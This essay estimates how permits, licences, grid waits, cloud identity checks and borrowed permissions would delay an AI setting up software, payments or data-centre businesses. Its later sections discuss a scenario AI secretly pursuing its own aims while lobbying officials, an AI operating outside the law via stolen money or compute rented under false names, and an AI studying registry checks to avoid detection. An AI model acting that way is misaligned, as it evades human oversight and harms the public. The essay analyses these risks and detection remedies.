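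In January 2024 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed that American cloud providers verify their foreign customers' identities (*Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency*, 2024). The bureau was following a January 2021 executive order on cyberattacks. Providers would have had to identify a customer's beneficial owners, including anyone with a quarter of the shares or substantial control, according to Bombach, Brennan and colleagues in *Cloud Services Compliance*.

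The consultation closed on 29 April 2024. Two years later, Digital Policy Alert's *User Identification Requirement in Rule to Implement AI Executive Order* still listed the proposal as under consideration. Providers have their own reasons to check customers, such as fraud, unpaid bills and sanctions, but the general duty to verify foreign customers never took effect. That duty would not have covered an AI that rented computers through an American company anyway.

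A narrower rule did take effect on 19 November 2026, after Chinese companies had found a way around export controls. They could not buy the most advanced American AI chips, but they could apparently rent time on them lawfully in other countries. Data centres in South-East Asia grew to meet this demand, and Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of the chips, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that the bureau had once advised that export rules did not cover providing computing capacity as a service.

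Under the new rule, suppliers need a licence if they know that advanced chips are going to a data centre that gives certain foreign companies access to a large amount of computing power. These are companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The threshold is equivalent to about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Each chip draws up to 700 watts, so 750 of them use up to about half a megawatt, compared with 100 megawatts for each of the data centres in the Texas queue.

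Suppliers must also obtain records of how a foreign data centre checks its customers, including who directly or indirectly owns them. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that suppliers must treat a refusal to provide this information as a warning sign. The rule also applies to chips already in place. According to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), data centres that already serve such customers above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence, which means until mid-February 2027. A customer that lawfully rented computers in October could therefore lose access to them in the spring.

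A company can rent factories and laboratories in much the same way. A contract manufacturer already has its building and environmental permits, and a contract laboratory has its equipment and trained staff. But the customer may still need a licence for the product. A company that pays another firm to make its new drug avoids building a factory, but the FDA still has to approve the drug, and the trials take just as long. The owner of the factory or laboratory also decides which orders to accept, and a factory with a full order book may have no free slot for months.

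### Hiring people

Most businesses use other people's professional licences. A company that needs a lawyer or a structural engineer can often hire one within days. British lawyers and accountants must identify their clients for many kinds of work, so an AI without a person or company behind it would have trouble becoming a client.

A professional who signs a document is responsible for it, so a careful one will read it first. If an AI drafts a 300-page engineering report in ten minutes and the engineer checks 20 pages an hour, the review takes 15 hours. The company could divide the report among several engineers, but each would want to know enough about the whole project before signing for a part.

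Some tasks only require a person to be physically present. RentAHuman, a website that software engineer Alexander Liteplo launched in February 2026, lets AI agents advertise jobs, choose applicants and pay them. Agents can connect to it directly, without a person operating the website. In early December, RentAHuman's *Hire humans for any task* advertised more than 787,000 profiles. According to Qazinform's *AI now hires humans for physical world tasks* (2026), hourly rates in February mostly ranged from $25 to almost $70, and the suggested jobs included attending meetings and signing or submitting documents. When Texas returned to paper applications for its permits, an agent could have hired someone to deliver them.

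Actual use looks much more modest. *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (YeckehZaare, 2026) covers 779 jobs found on such sites on 31 May 2026, nearly all on RentAHuman. According to their labels, humans had posted 676 of them and AI agents or bots only 72, under 20 displayed names. Nobody can verify the labels, and an agent may act for a person who made all the decisions. More than half the jobs had been cancelled by then, although that doesn't prove that nobody could do them. Two rival sites had one listing between them.

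Liteplo also says that people post most of the jobs. He told Pérez Colomé (2026), in *Hire a human*, that the work is basic because the site focuses on tasks anyone can do. In October a Hungarian artist paid someone $70 to stand in a Budapest square for two hours with a sign saying that an AI had hired them. Someone in Porto earned €9 for walking in circles in front of the city hall.

An AI agent can use the marketplace to find a willing person quickly and cheaply for a small errand, but this doesn't show that it can find someone to take responsibility for a company. JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026), a commentary by an Iranian lawyer, notes that the contract must belong to someone other than the agent, such as its developer or the company that owns the account. Payment runs over ordinary card and bank networks, so the agent needs access to an account before it can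 hire anyone that way. The site also refused to register the lawyer because he was in Iran.

Job posters also check workers. In YeckehZaare's sample, 31% of the jobs required workers to prove their identity and 37% asked for photos. Jobs labelled as posted by an agent or bot required physical work, proof of location or repeated checks more often than those labelled as posted by a human (75% compared with 55%). This could be because software can't inspect a place in person, but with so few posters the difference may be chance.

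### A private gatekeeper instead of a public one

Using a permission that someone else holds mostly means waiting for a private business instead of an official. The table compares the waits, using cases and estimates from this and earlier sections.

| What the newcomer wants | Using an existing permission | Obtaining its own | Who still has to agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| A British financial firm | 41 days for approval, plus the search and negotiations | 138 days, plus preparation | The seller and the regulator |
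| An American bank | 349 days (LendingClub) | About three and a half years (Varo) | The seller and several regulators |
| Accounts to offer to customers | About two years from founding (Varo) | About three more years for Varo | The partner bank |
| Computing power | Minutes for a small order | Years for a large data centre | The provider, and sometimes the US government |
| A solicitor's work | Often days | Two years after a degree or equivalent | The solicitor |

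A private business can decide faster because it has no statutory waiting period or public hearing, and it wants the customer's money. It can also refuse without giving reasons. A licence holder can usually appeal if a regulator withdraws the licence, but a cloud customer whose provider closes the account often has only the rights in the contract.

These risks add up when a company borrows everything. Suppose it depends on a partner bank, a cloud provider, a contract manufacturer and a law firm, and each has a 5% chance of leaving in a given year. If they decide independently, the chance of losing at least one is

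1 − 0.95⁴ ≈ 19%

With two suppliers of each kind, the chance that both suppliers of at least one kind leave in the same year falls to about 1%. An AI could manage the additional contracts without much trouble, though the company would have to pay for them. The weak assumption is that suppliers leave independently of one another. If a newspaper revealed that an AI controlled the company, all eight might leave in the same week.

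### When spare capacity runs out

One bank charter can serve many partners, until the bank runs short of capital or its supervisors object to its growth. But buying a licensed firm only moves a licence from one owner to another. If ten newcomers each want a bank and only two are for sale, the price rises and eight newcomers still need a charter. Many more change-of-control notices would also lengthen the approval queue, just as more applications would for new firms, since the FCA decided only 1,221 notices in 2025/26.

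Computing power has a harder limit, because somebody has to build it. Suppose an AI needs 300 megawatts of data centres and finds 100 megawatts to rent. It can use those 100 megawatts as soon as it signs the contract. For the other 200, somebody must get permits, build and wait for a grid connection, which took 49 months in the invented example in the previous section. Paying more might persuade other customers to give up their space, but those customers would then have to wait instead.

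An AI with borrowed capacity can at least earn money during those 49 months, as Varo did while it waited for its charter. A landlord may also start building on the strength of the AI's contracts, before the AI has any permits. That shortens the AI's wait only if the landlord applied early enough. A landlord is unlikely to put up $5 million in security for a grid connection without some confidence that the tenant will still be there when the power comes on.

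Heavy use of permissions that others hold can also lead governments to make new rules. When Chinese companies rented a modest number of chips abroad, the legal status of their access was unsettled, but the US government largely left it alone. Once the trade was large enough to show up in national import figures, the US government imposed a licence requirement. The same rule requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American companies that meet reporting requirements. New data centres there may therefore have to wait for an export licence as well as for permits and electricity, even if their future customers have nothing to do with China.

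## Three timelines and the dispute over what they show

How much time a fast AI could save depends on the type of business being opened. A software firm has to register and open a bank account, a payments firm also needs a licence, and a data centre needs land, permits and electricity.

The tables below compare an applicant who works at ordinary speed, one who works ten times as fast, and one whose own work takes no time. Where stages overlap, only the longest counts. Some of the stage times come from official figures in earlier sections, and the rest are round assumptions. All three cases assume that every application succeeds the first time, that money is available, that a human is willing to take responsibility for the company from the first day, and that faster filing by others doesn't lengthen the queues. These four assumptions favour the applicant, so real totals would usually be longer.

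### An online software firm

A British company wants to sell a program online. It needs no licence.

| Stage | Overlaps with | Ordinary speed | Ten times | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing the program | Both other stages | 60 days | 6 days | 0 days |
| Registering the company | Writing the program | 1.5 days | 1.05 days | 1 day |
| Opening a bank account, after registration | Writing the program | 7 days | 4.3 days | 4 days |
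| Total until the first sale | | 60 days | 6 days | 5 days |

The 60 days of programming are invented. The registration figure adds half a day of preparation to the registry's usual 24 hours. Most owners in Kyckr's British survey had an account within a week. The table counts three of those seven days as the applicant's own work, which is an assumption.

At ordinary speed the gates cause no delay, because the company has its account long before the program is ready. At ten times that speed the gates and the program take almost equally long, and at higher speeds the gates alone determine the total time. The assumption about how the bank classifies the firm changes the minimum most. If the bank treats the company as a hard case and needs 14 days for its own review, as in the Hong Kong example, the minimum rises from 5 days to 15.

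### A payments firm

The second company wants to hold and transfer British customers' money, so it needs authorisation from the FCA.

| Stage | Overlaps with | Ordinary speed | Ten times | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing the software | All other stages | 60 days | 6 days | 0 days |
| Registering the company | Drafting and hiring | 1.5 days | 1.05 days | 1 day |
| Drafting the application | Hiring | 90 days | 9 days | 0 days |
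| Hiring the accountable managers | Drafting | 30 days | 30 days | 30 days |
| The FCA's review | Bank account | 180 days | 126 days | 120 days |
| Opening an account for customers' money | The FCA's review | 45 days | 17 days | 14 days |
| Total until opening | | 270 days | 156 days | 150 days |

The 180 days are the recent median for payment and electronic-money firms. The FCA doesn't publish a breakdown of that time, so the share the firm spends answering questions, 60 days, is an assumption. The times for drafting and hiring are also assumptions, and the time for the bank account comes from the 45-day example from Hong Kong.

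Unlimited speed cuts the total by less than half. The minimum depends most on how much of the FCA's 180 days is its own time. If all of it were, the minimum would be 210 days. If the FCA accepted the first file as complete and then used its full three-month deadline, it would be about 120 days. Going from tenfold to unlimited speed saves only six days.

### A data centre on new land

The third case is the data centre from the section on permits, with a search for land added at the start.

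| Stage | Overlaps with | Ordinary speed | Ten times | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding land and agreeing an option | Nothing | 4 months | 1.3 months | 1 month |
| Zoning | Grid connection | 9 months | 6.3 months | 6 months |
| Building permit | Grid connection | 4 months | 2.2 months | 2 months |
| Construction | Grid connection | 18 months | 18 months | 18 months |
| Grid connection | Zoning, permit and construction | 48 months | 48 months | 48 months |
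| Final tests and inspection | Nothing | 1 month | 1 month | 1 month |
| Total until opening | | 53 months | 50.3 months | 50 months |

The developer's own work is assumed to take three of the four months spent on land, three of the nine on zoning and two of the four on the building permit. Doing these eight months of work instantly would bring the opening forward by only three months, because the other five fall within the wait for electricity.

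If the developer generates its own power, the total drops to 36 months at ordinary speed and 28 months without limit, as long as the generators and their air permits arrive before the building is finished. This assumption changes the total more than any other in the three cases.

### Borrowed permissions and faster gatekeepers

A newcomer can also use somebody else's permission, and gatekeepers can use AI as well. To include the second possibility, the formula needs another term:

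T = a/s + q/r + f

*q* is the time a file spends in the gatekeeper's queue and under desk review, *r* is how many times faster the gatekeeper gets through that work, and *f* is the time taken by steps that neither side's software can speed up, such as hearings, construction and other people's decisions. In the table, *r* is 10.

| Business | Route | Ordinary speed | Ten times | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
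| Software firm | Its own company and account | 60 days | 6 days | 5 days |
| | Selling through an existing company | 60 days | 6 days | 1 day |
| | Gatekeepers ten times as fast | 60 days | 6 days | Half a day |
| Payments firm | Its own licence | 270 days | 156 days | 150 days |
| | Buying a licensed firm | 185 days | 131 days | 125 days |
| | Acting as a licensed firm's agent | 60 days | 33 days | 30 days |
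| | Gatekeepers ten times as fast | 189 days | 75 days | 69 days |
| Data centre | New land | 53 months | 50.3 months | 50 months |
| | Renting finished space | 3 months | 1.2 months | 1 month |
| | Gatekeepers ten times as fast | 32.4 months | 25.2 months | 24.4 months |

For the borrowed routes, the table assumes that an existing company agrees within a day to sell the program. Finding and buying a licensed firm takes 120 days, half of which is the buyer's own work. The FCA's decision adds 65 days, the time within which it decides three-quarters of such purchases. Persuading a licensed firm to accept an agent takes 60 days, half of which is the newcomer's own work, and the FCA usually registers the agent the same day. A large lease takes three months to negotiate, including two months of the tenant's own work, assuming the landlord has space and chips available.

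The registry and the bank, the faster gatekeepers, spend all their time on desk work. The FCA needs 30 of its 120 days for interviews and senior decisions, whatever software it uses. Public notices, the hearing and the vote take four of the six months the county spends on zoning. Studies and queueing take 30 months of the grid connection, and building the lines takes the other 18. The wait for American power plants divides in roughly the same way, with well over half spent getting a connection agreement.

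An ordinary developer with fast gatekeepers opens a data centre after 32 months, while an infinitely fast developer facing today's gatekeepers takes 50. The software firm would save more time by speeding up its own work, which takes up most of its timeline, than by getting faster gatekeepers. For the payments firm and the data centre, sharing somebody else's permission saves more time than speeding up either the applicant or the gatekeepers. An ordinary tenant who finds space in somebody else's data centre is running computers after three months.

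### The case that institutions set the pace

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, think limits like these will make AI's effects gradual. In their newsletter AI as Normal Technology, named after their 2025 essay, they compare AI to electricity and expect profound changes. But they argue that many limits on an AI's power lie outside the system, so the AI can't remove them by improving its own design.

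Narayanan's slides for a World Bank conference divide the path from invention to effect into four stages: researchers develop a capability, companies turn it into products, early users try them, and organisations and laws adapt. Each stage has its own speed limits. The last is the least predictable, because it often requires many people to agree on a change. One example is air traffic control, which still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology although everybody can see the harm the delay causes.

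The data centre fits well with Narayanan and Kapoor's view that AI tends to speed up the parts of a job that were not holding it back. AI can draft the zoning papers faster, but the grid operator still takes four years. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect AI to feed arms races in competitive fields such as law, where both sides work harder and neither gains. A developer and its opponents exchanging thousands of AI-written arguments would be an example.

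The software firm seems to fit less well, because a fast applicant can open it ten times sooner, but the table stops at the first possible sale. Customers still have to find the program, trust it and change how they work. In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor pointed out that fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's users used its "thinking" models on any given day, almost a year after their release. Slow customers would matter less to a firm that sells to other AI agents or makes its money by trading.

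Narayanan and Kapoor call their view a prescription as well as a prediction, because they think many of the limits should stay outside the AI system. Their prediction therefore depends partly on politics, since a legislature can abolish a licence but can't remove the physical work of building a grid. They also concede that they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design better AI systems. If they are wrong, they expect to be wrong about the whole framework, not just the dates.

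*AI is Not Normal Technology* accepts that the effects may come gradually, at least at first, but denies that this makes AI an ordinary tool. The three timelines can't settle that objection because they measure how long a business takes to open, which gives little evidence of how well anyone could control it afterwards.

### Amodei's middle position

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, asks how much extra intelligence helps when other things are scarce. He gives the example of an air force that has run out of planes, which gains little from more pilots. He lists five factors that can limit what intelligence achieves: the speed of the outside world, missing data, problems too chaotic to predict, physical laws and what he calls constraints from humans. These human constraints include legal requirements for clinical trials, people's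 habits and the behaviour of governments.

He expects these factors to limit AI heavily at first. He thinks AI will increasingly find ways around them over time, though some will never disappear. For example, AI might help improve the clinical trial system or set up new jurisdictions where trials involve less bureaucracy.

Amodei imagines AI that works 10 to 100 times as fast as people, which covers the range between the second and third columns of the tables. The short-term part of his argument fits the data centre, where such an AI saves about three months out of 53. The longer-term part fits the payments firm. Applying faster for its own licence cuts the wait from 270 days to between 150 and 156, but becoming the agent of a firm that already has a licence cuts it to about a month. This route takes a good idea and some persuasion rather than speed, and intelligence alone doesn't guarantee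 it because the other firm has to consent.

Readers have criticised the essay from both sides. *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* (2024), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, considers human imperfections and existing laws more binding than Amodei does, and so expects slower progress. On the forum LessWrong, where the essay was also posted, a commenter asked how anyone could be confident that most of Amodei's bottlenecks can't be bypassed, when AI might put more thought into each of them than all of civilisation has put into any topic so far.

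The cases give the commenter some support where the wait comes from rules and desk work, and hardly any where it comes from construction. They don't show how willing people would be to change the rules, which is the doubt raised in the blog post.

Amodei also assumes an AI that shares human aims and so would not want to break laws or harm society to get things done faster. He leaves the case of an AI with other aims, which worries many safety researchers, to the discussion of risks.

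### The case that the gates matter little

A dangerous AI system may need very few of these approvals, which is one reason to discount them as a source of delay. Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* separates bottlenecks that slow AI research, such as a shortage of computing power, from those that slow automation, such as factory building times and regulations. Business permits mostly belong to the second group. An AI that improves itself inside a laboratory's existing data centre needs no bank account or zoning vote, so it could become far more capable before applying for any approval.

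Kapoor and Narayanan agree that institutional delay does not protect against deliberate harm, because an attacker does not have to wait for organisations to change how they work. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), they explain that their argument about slow adoption applies to jobs and the economy. For misuse, they ask whether a new capability helps attackers more than defenders, and how well society can withstand an attack.

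The software firm supports this argument best. Five days is too short to protect anybody, and an AI that needs only rented computers and a way to receive money doesn't need most of the permissions in the other two cases. The argument is weaker for an AI that needs a factory or hundreds of megawatts of its own.

#### A state that waives the rules

An AI could also act through an institution that can change the rules, as happens in *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others. In one of its two endings, an AI called Agent-5 secretly pursues its own aims while advising senior American officials. It could attempt a coup, but humans might still switch it off, so it prefers ordinary lobbying and trading favours.

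In the scenario, the United States and China, each afraid of the other's weapons, create special economic zones for new factories and laboratories in 2028. The governments waive bureaucratic requirements in the zones, and the AI plans everything there and instructs human workers through phones and augmented-reality glasses. By the end of the year the zones produce a million robots a month. New medicines still have to pass through the FDA, at an "excruciatingly slow" speed.

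If a zone supplied the land for the data centre and required no zoning vote, building permit or grid study, the wait would fall from 50 months to 19. Construction and the grid lines would still take 18 months each, in parallel, and the final tests another month. That is too slow for the scenario. Even with permits waived, Agent-5 has to build much faster than people do now to reach a million robots a month by the end of 2028.

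A government could move sooner by taking over existing buildings. In the scenario, the White House draws up a plan to seize rival companies' data centres under the Defense Production Act, which would raise the leading company's share of the world's computing power from 20% to 50%. For that company, this would resemble renting, except that the previous owners wouldn't have to agree.

#### Growth that repeats

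*The Industrial Explosion*, a paper from the research group Forethought, describes three stages that could follow if AI could direct or replace all physical labour. In the first, AI tells human workers what to do, which could increase physical output tenfold within a few years. In the second, robots build more robots and factories, and their total number could double about once a year. In the third, which depends on nanotechnology, tiny machines assemble other structures. According to the paper, the speed of the first stage would depend on regulation and on how quickly people adapt.

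The physicist Damon Binder reached a similar figure from the US government's input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other. In AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, he estimates that if machines did all the work, physical output would double about every year instead of every few decades. Forethought's July 2026 interview with him, *How fast is post-AGI growth*, presents roughly annual doubling as the result even under conservative assumptions and heavy regulation.

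A simple model shows why the treatment of permits matters so much to such estimates. If factories could double in number every year, with each new one starting work at once, they would grow at a continuous rate of ln 2, or about 0.69 a year. If each new factory first has to wait *d* years, the growth rate *r* satisfies

r = 0.69 × e^(−rd)

An eight-month wait, the minimum for zoning and a building permit in the data centre case, raises the doubling time from 12 months to about 17. A four-year wait, like the one for the grid, raises it to about 33 months. Over ten years, output grows about 1,000-fold if it doubles every 12 months, about 130-fold if it doubles every 17 months, and about 12-fold if it doubles every 33 months.

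Permits therefore don't stop this kind of growth, but they slow it enormously if every factory needs them. The model assumes that Binder's annual figure leaves out such waits, though his allowance for heavy regulation may partly include them. It also assumes that nobody applies early, but an owner who expects to need fifty factories could request all the permits now and have them by the time the robots are ready.

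Binder argues that competition would make it hard for a country to hold back growth. Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world*, a conversation between the researchers Tom Davidson and Will MacAskill, discusses why authoritarian governments might have an advantage in such a race. In the model, a government that can cancel permits by decree gains more each time its factories double, which may be one reason. But Texas, known for light regulation, stopped approving data centres within a day of the governor's order, so officials under political pressure can add delays as quickly as they remove them.

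#### An AI that ignores the law

An AI might not apply for approval at all. METR, an American organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, sees no decisive barrier to sufficiently capable AIs operating and spreading without authorisation.

Breaking the law saves a different amount of time in each of the three cases. An AI could sell software, or steal money online, without registering anything. It could also take deposits without a licence, but it would have to attract customers who don't check the FCA's register and move the money through banks or digital currencies that allow it. It couldn't hide a 100-megawatt building from the neighbours or the power company. xAI ran its gas turbines for more than a year on a disputed exemption, but people knew where they were and whom to sue. An AI in hiding would more plausibly break into other people's computers or rent small amounts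 of computing power under false names.

### Delay and detection

The gates delay the software firm by only five days. By the sixth day, Companies House has a verified director and an address, the bank has identified the owner and recorded what the account is for, and the cloud provider knows who pays the bill. The bank can freeze the money and the provider can switch off the machines. These gates do almost nothing to slow a fast AI, but they give investigators names to start from and several ways to stop the business.

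A long wait doesn't guarantee a useful record, either. Projects in Texas wait years for a grid connection, yet the governor's auditors still had to ask who owned and controlled them. The American tax office issues a company's tax number immediately, but requires a human's name on the form.

A newcomer that relies on another firm's permission still leaves a record, but in a different place. If it becomes the agent of a licensed payments firm, its name appears in a public register. If it rents computers, only the provider may know, and a small order may leave little more than payment card details. An AI that steals computing power files no application, so detection depends on the victim's security logs.

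Kapoor and Narayanan suggest adding checks at points that even a lawbreaker would have to pass. Someone who wants to make a biological weapon, for example, has to obtain materials and specialised equipment. Their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute therefore recommends better screening of synthetic biology orders and closer tracking of who has access to dangerous materials. A quick check of this kind could expose a dangerous buyer, and an honest laboratory would barely notice it.

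#### Identifying the agent

A registry may record the human behind a company but not which AI is acting for it. In an example from Arbel and colleagues, AI agents improve a home internet connection. Three months later, federal agents knock on the door because the network has been using a defence contractor's connection. Some of the AI agents no longer exist. The one that approved the connection gave a name and version number, but nobody admits to having run it, so the investigators cannot use that record to trace who did.

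*IDs for AI Systems* (Alan Chan and colleagues, 2024) proposes one remedy, giving each running copy of an AI system an identifier. A business that deals with an AI agent could use the identifier to look up information such as whom to contact if the agent malfunctions. This seems most useful where an agent can do real damage, for example by making payments. The "know your agent" checks that Ant, Visa and Mastercard are developing would serve a similar purpose for payment firms.

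In the payments case, an identifier could show the FCA or a bank which of a firm's agents had sent a suspicious transfer, so the firm could stop that agent and keep serving its customers. Without an identifier, the bank might have to freeze the firm's whole account.

Arbel and colleagues compare tracing an AI's actions to a human with the KYC checks that banks already carry out. But both can lead to a real person who has merely lent their name. An agent's identifier shows which copy of the AI acted only if other software can't use it. Like the A-corp's credentials, identifiers also work only if banks, cloud providers and other firms turn away agents without them.

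#### Who reads the records

A more basic objection is that records help only if someone reads them. For a long time the British register contained claims that nobody had checked, and some of the company-formation firms in the email experiments didn't ask for identity documents, so they would have had no document to read.

How well people check a company's records strongly affects whether they notice that its director doesn't really control it. If they have a 3% chance of noticing each month, they have about an even chance of noticing within two years (1 − 0.97^24 ≈ 52%). If they check the same records only a tenth as well, with a 0.3% chance each month, the two-year figure falls to about 7%.

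AI could make the reading much cheaper. Kolt expects AI agents to help enforce the law as well as be subject to it, and thinks their capacity to process information could both strengthen and undermine institutions built on the rule of law. A registry's software could compare every director, address and payment pattern each night, which no human staff could do. An applicant's AI could study the same patterns and avoid them, for example by spreading the applicant's companies across many directors. The applicant would then need more people willing to lend their names, any of whom might reveal the arrangement.
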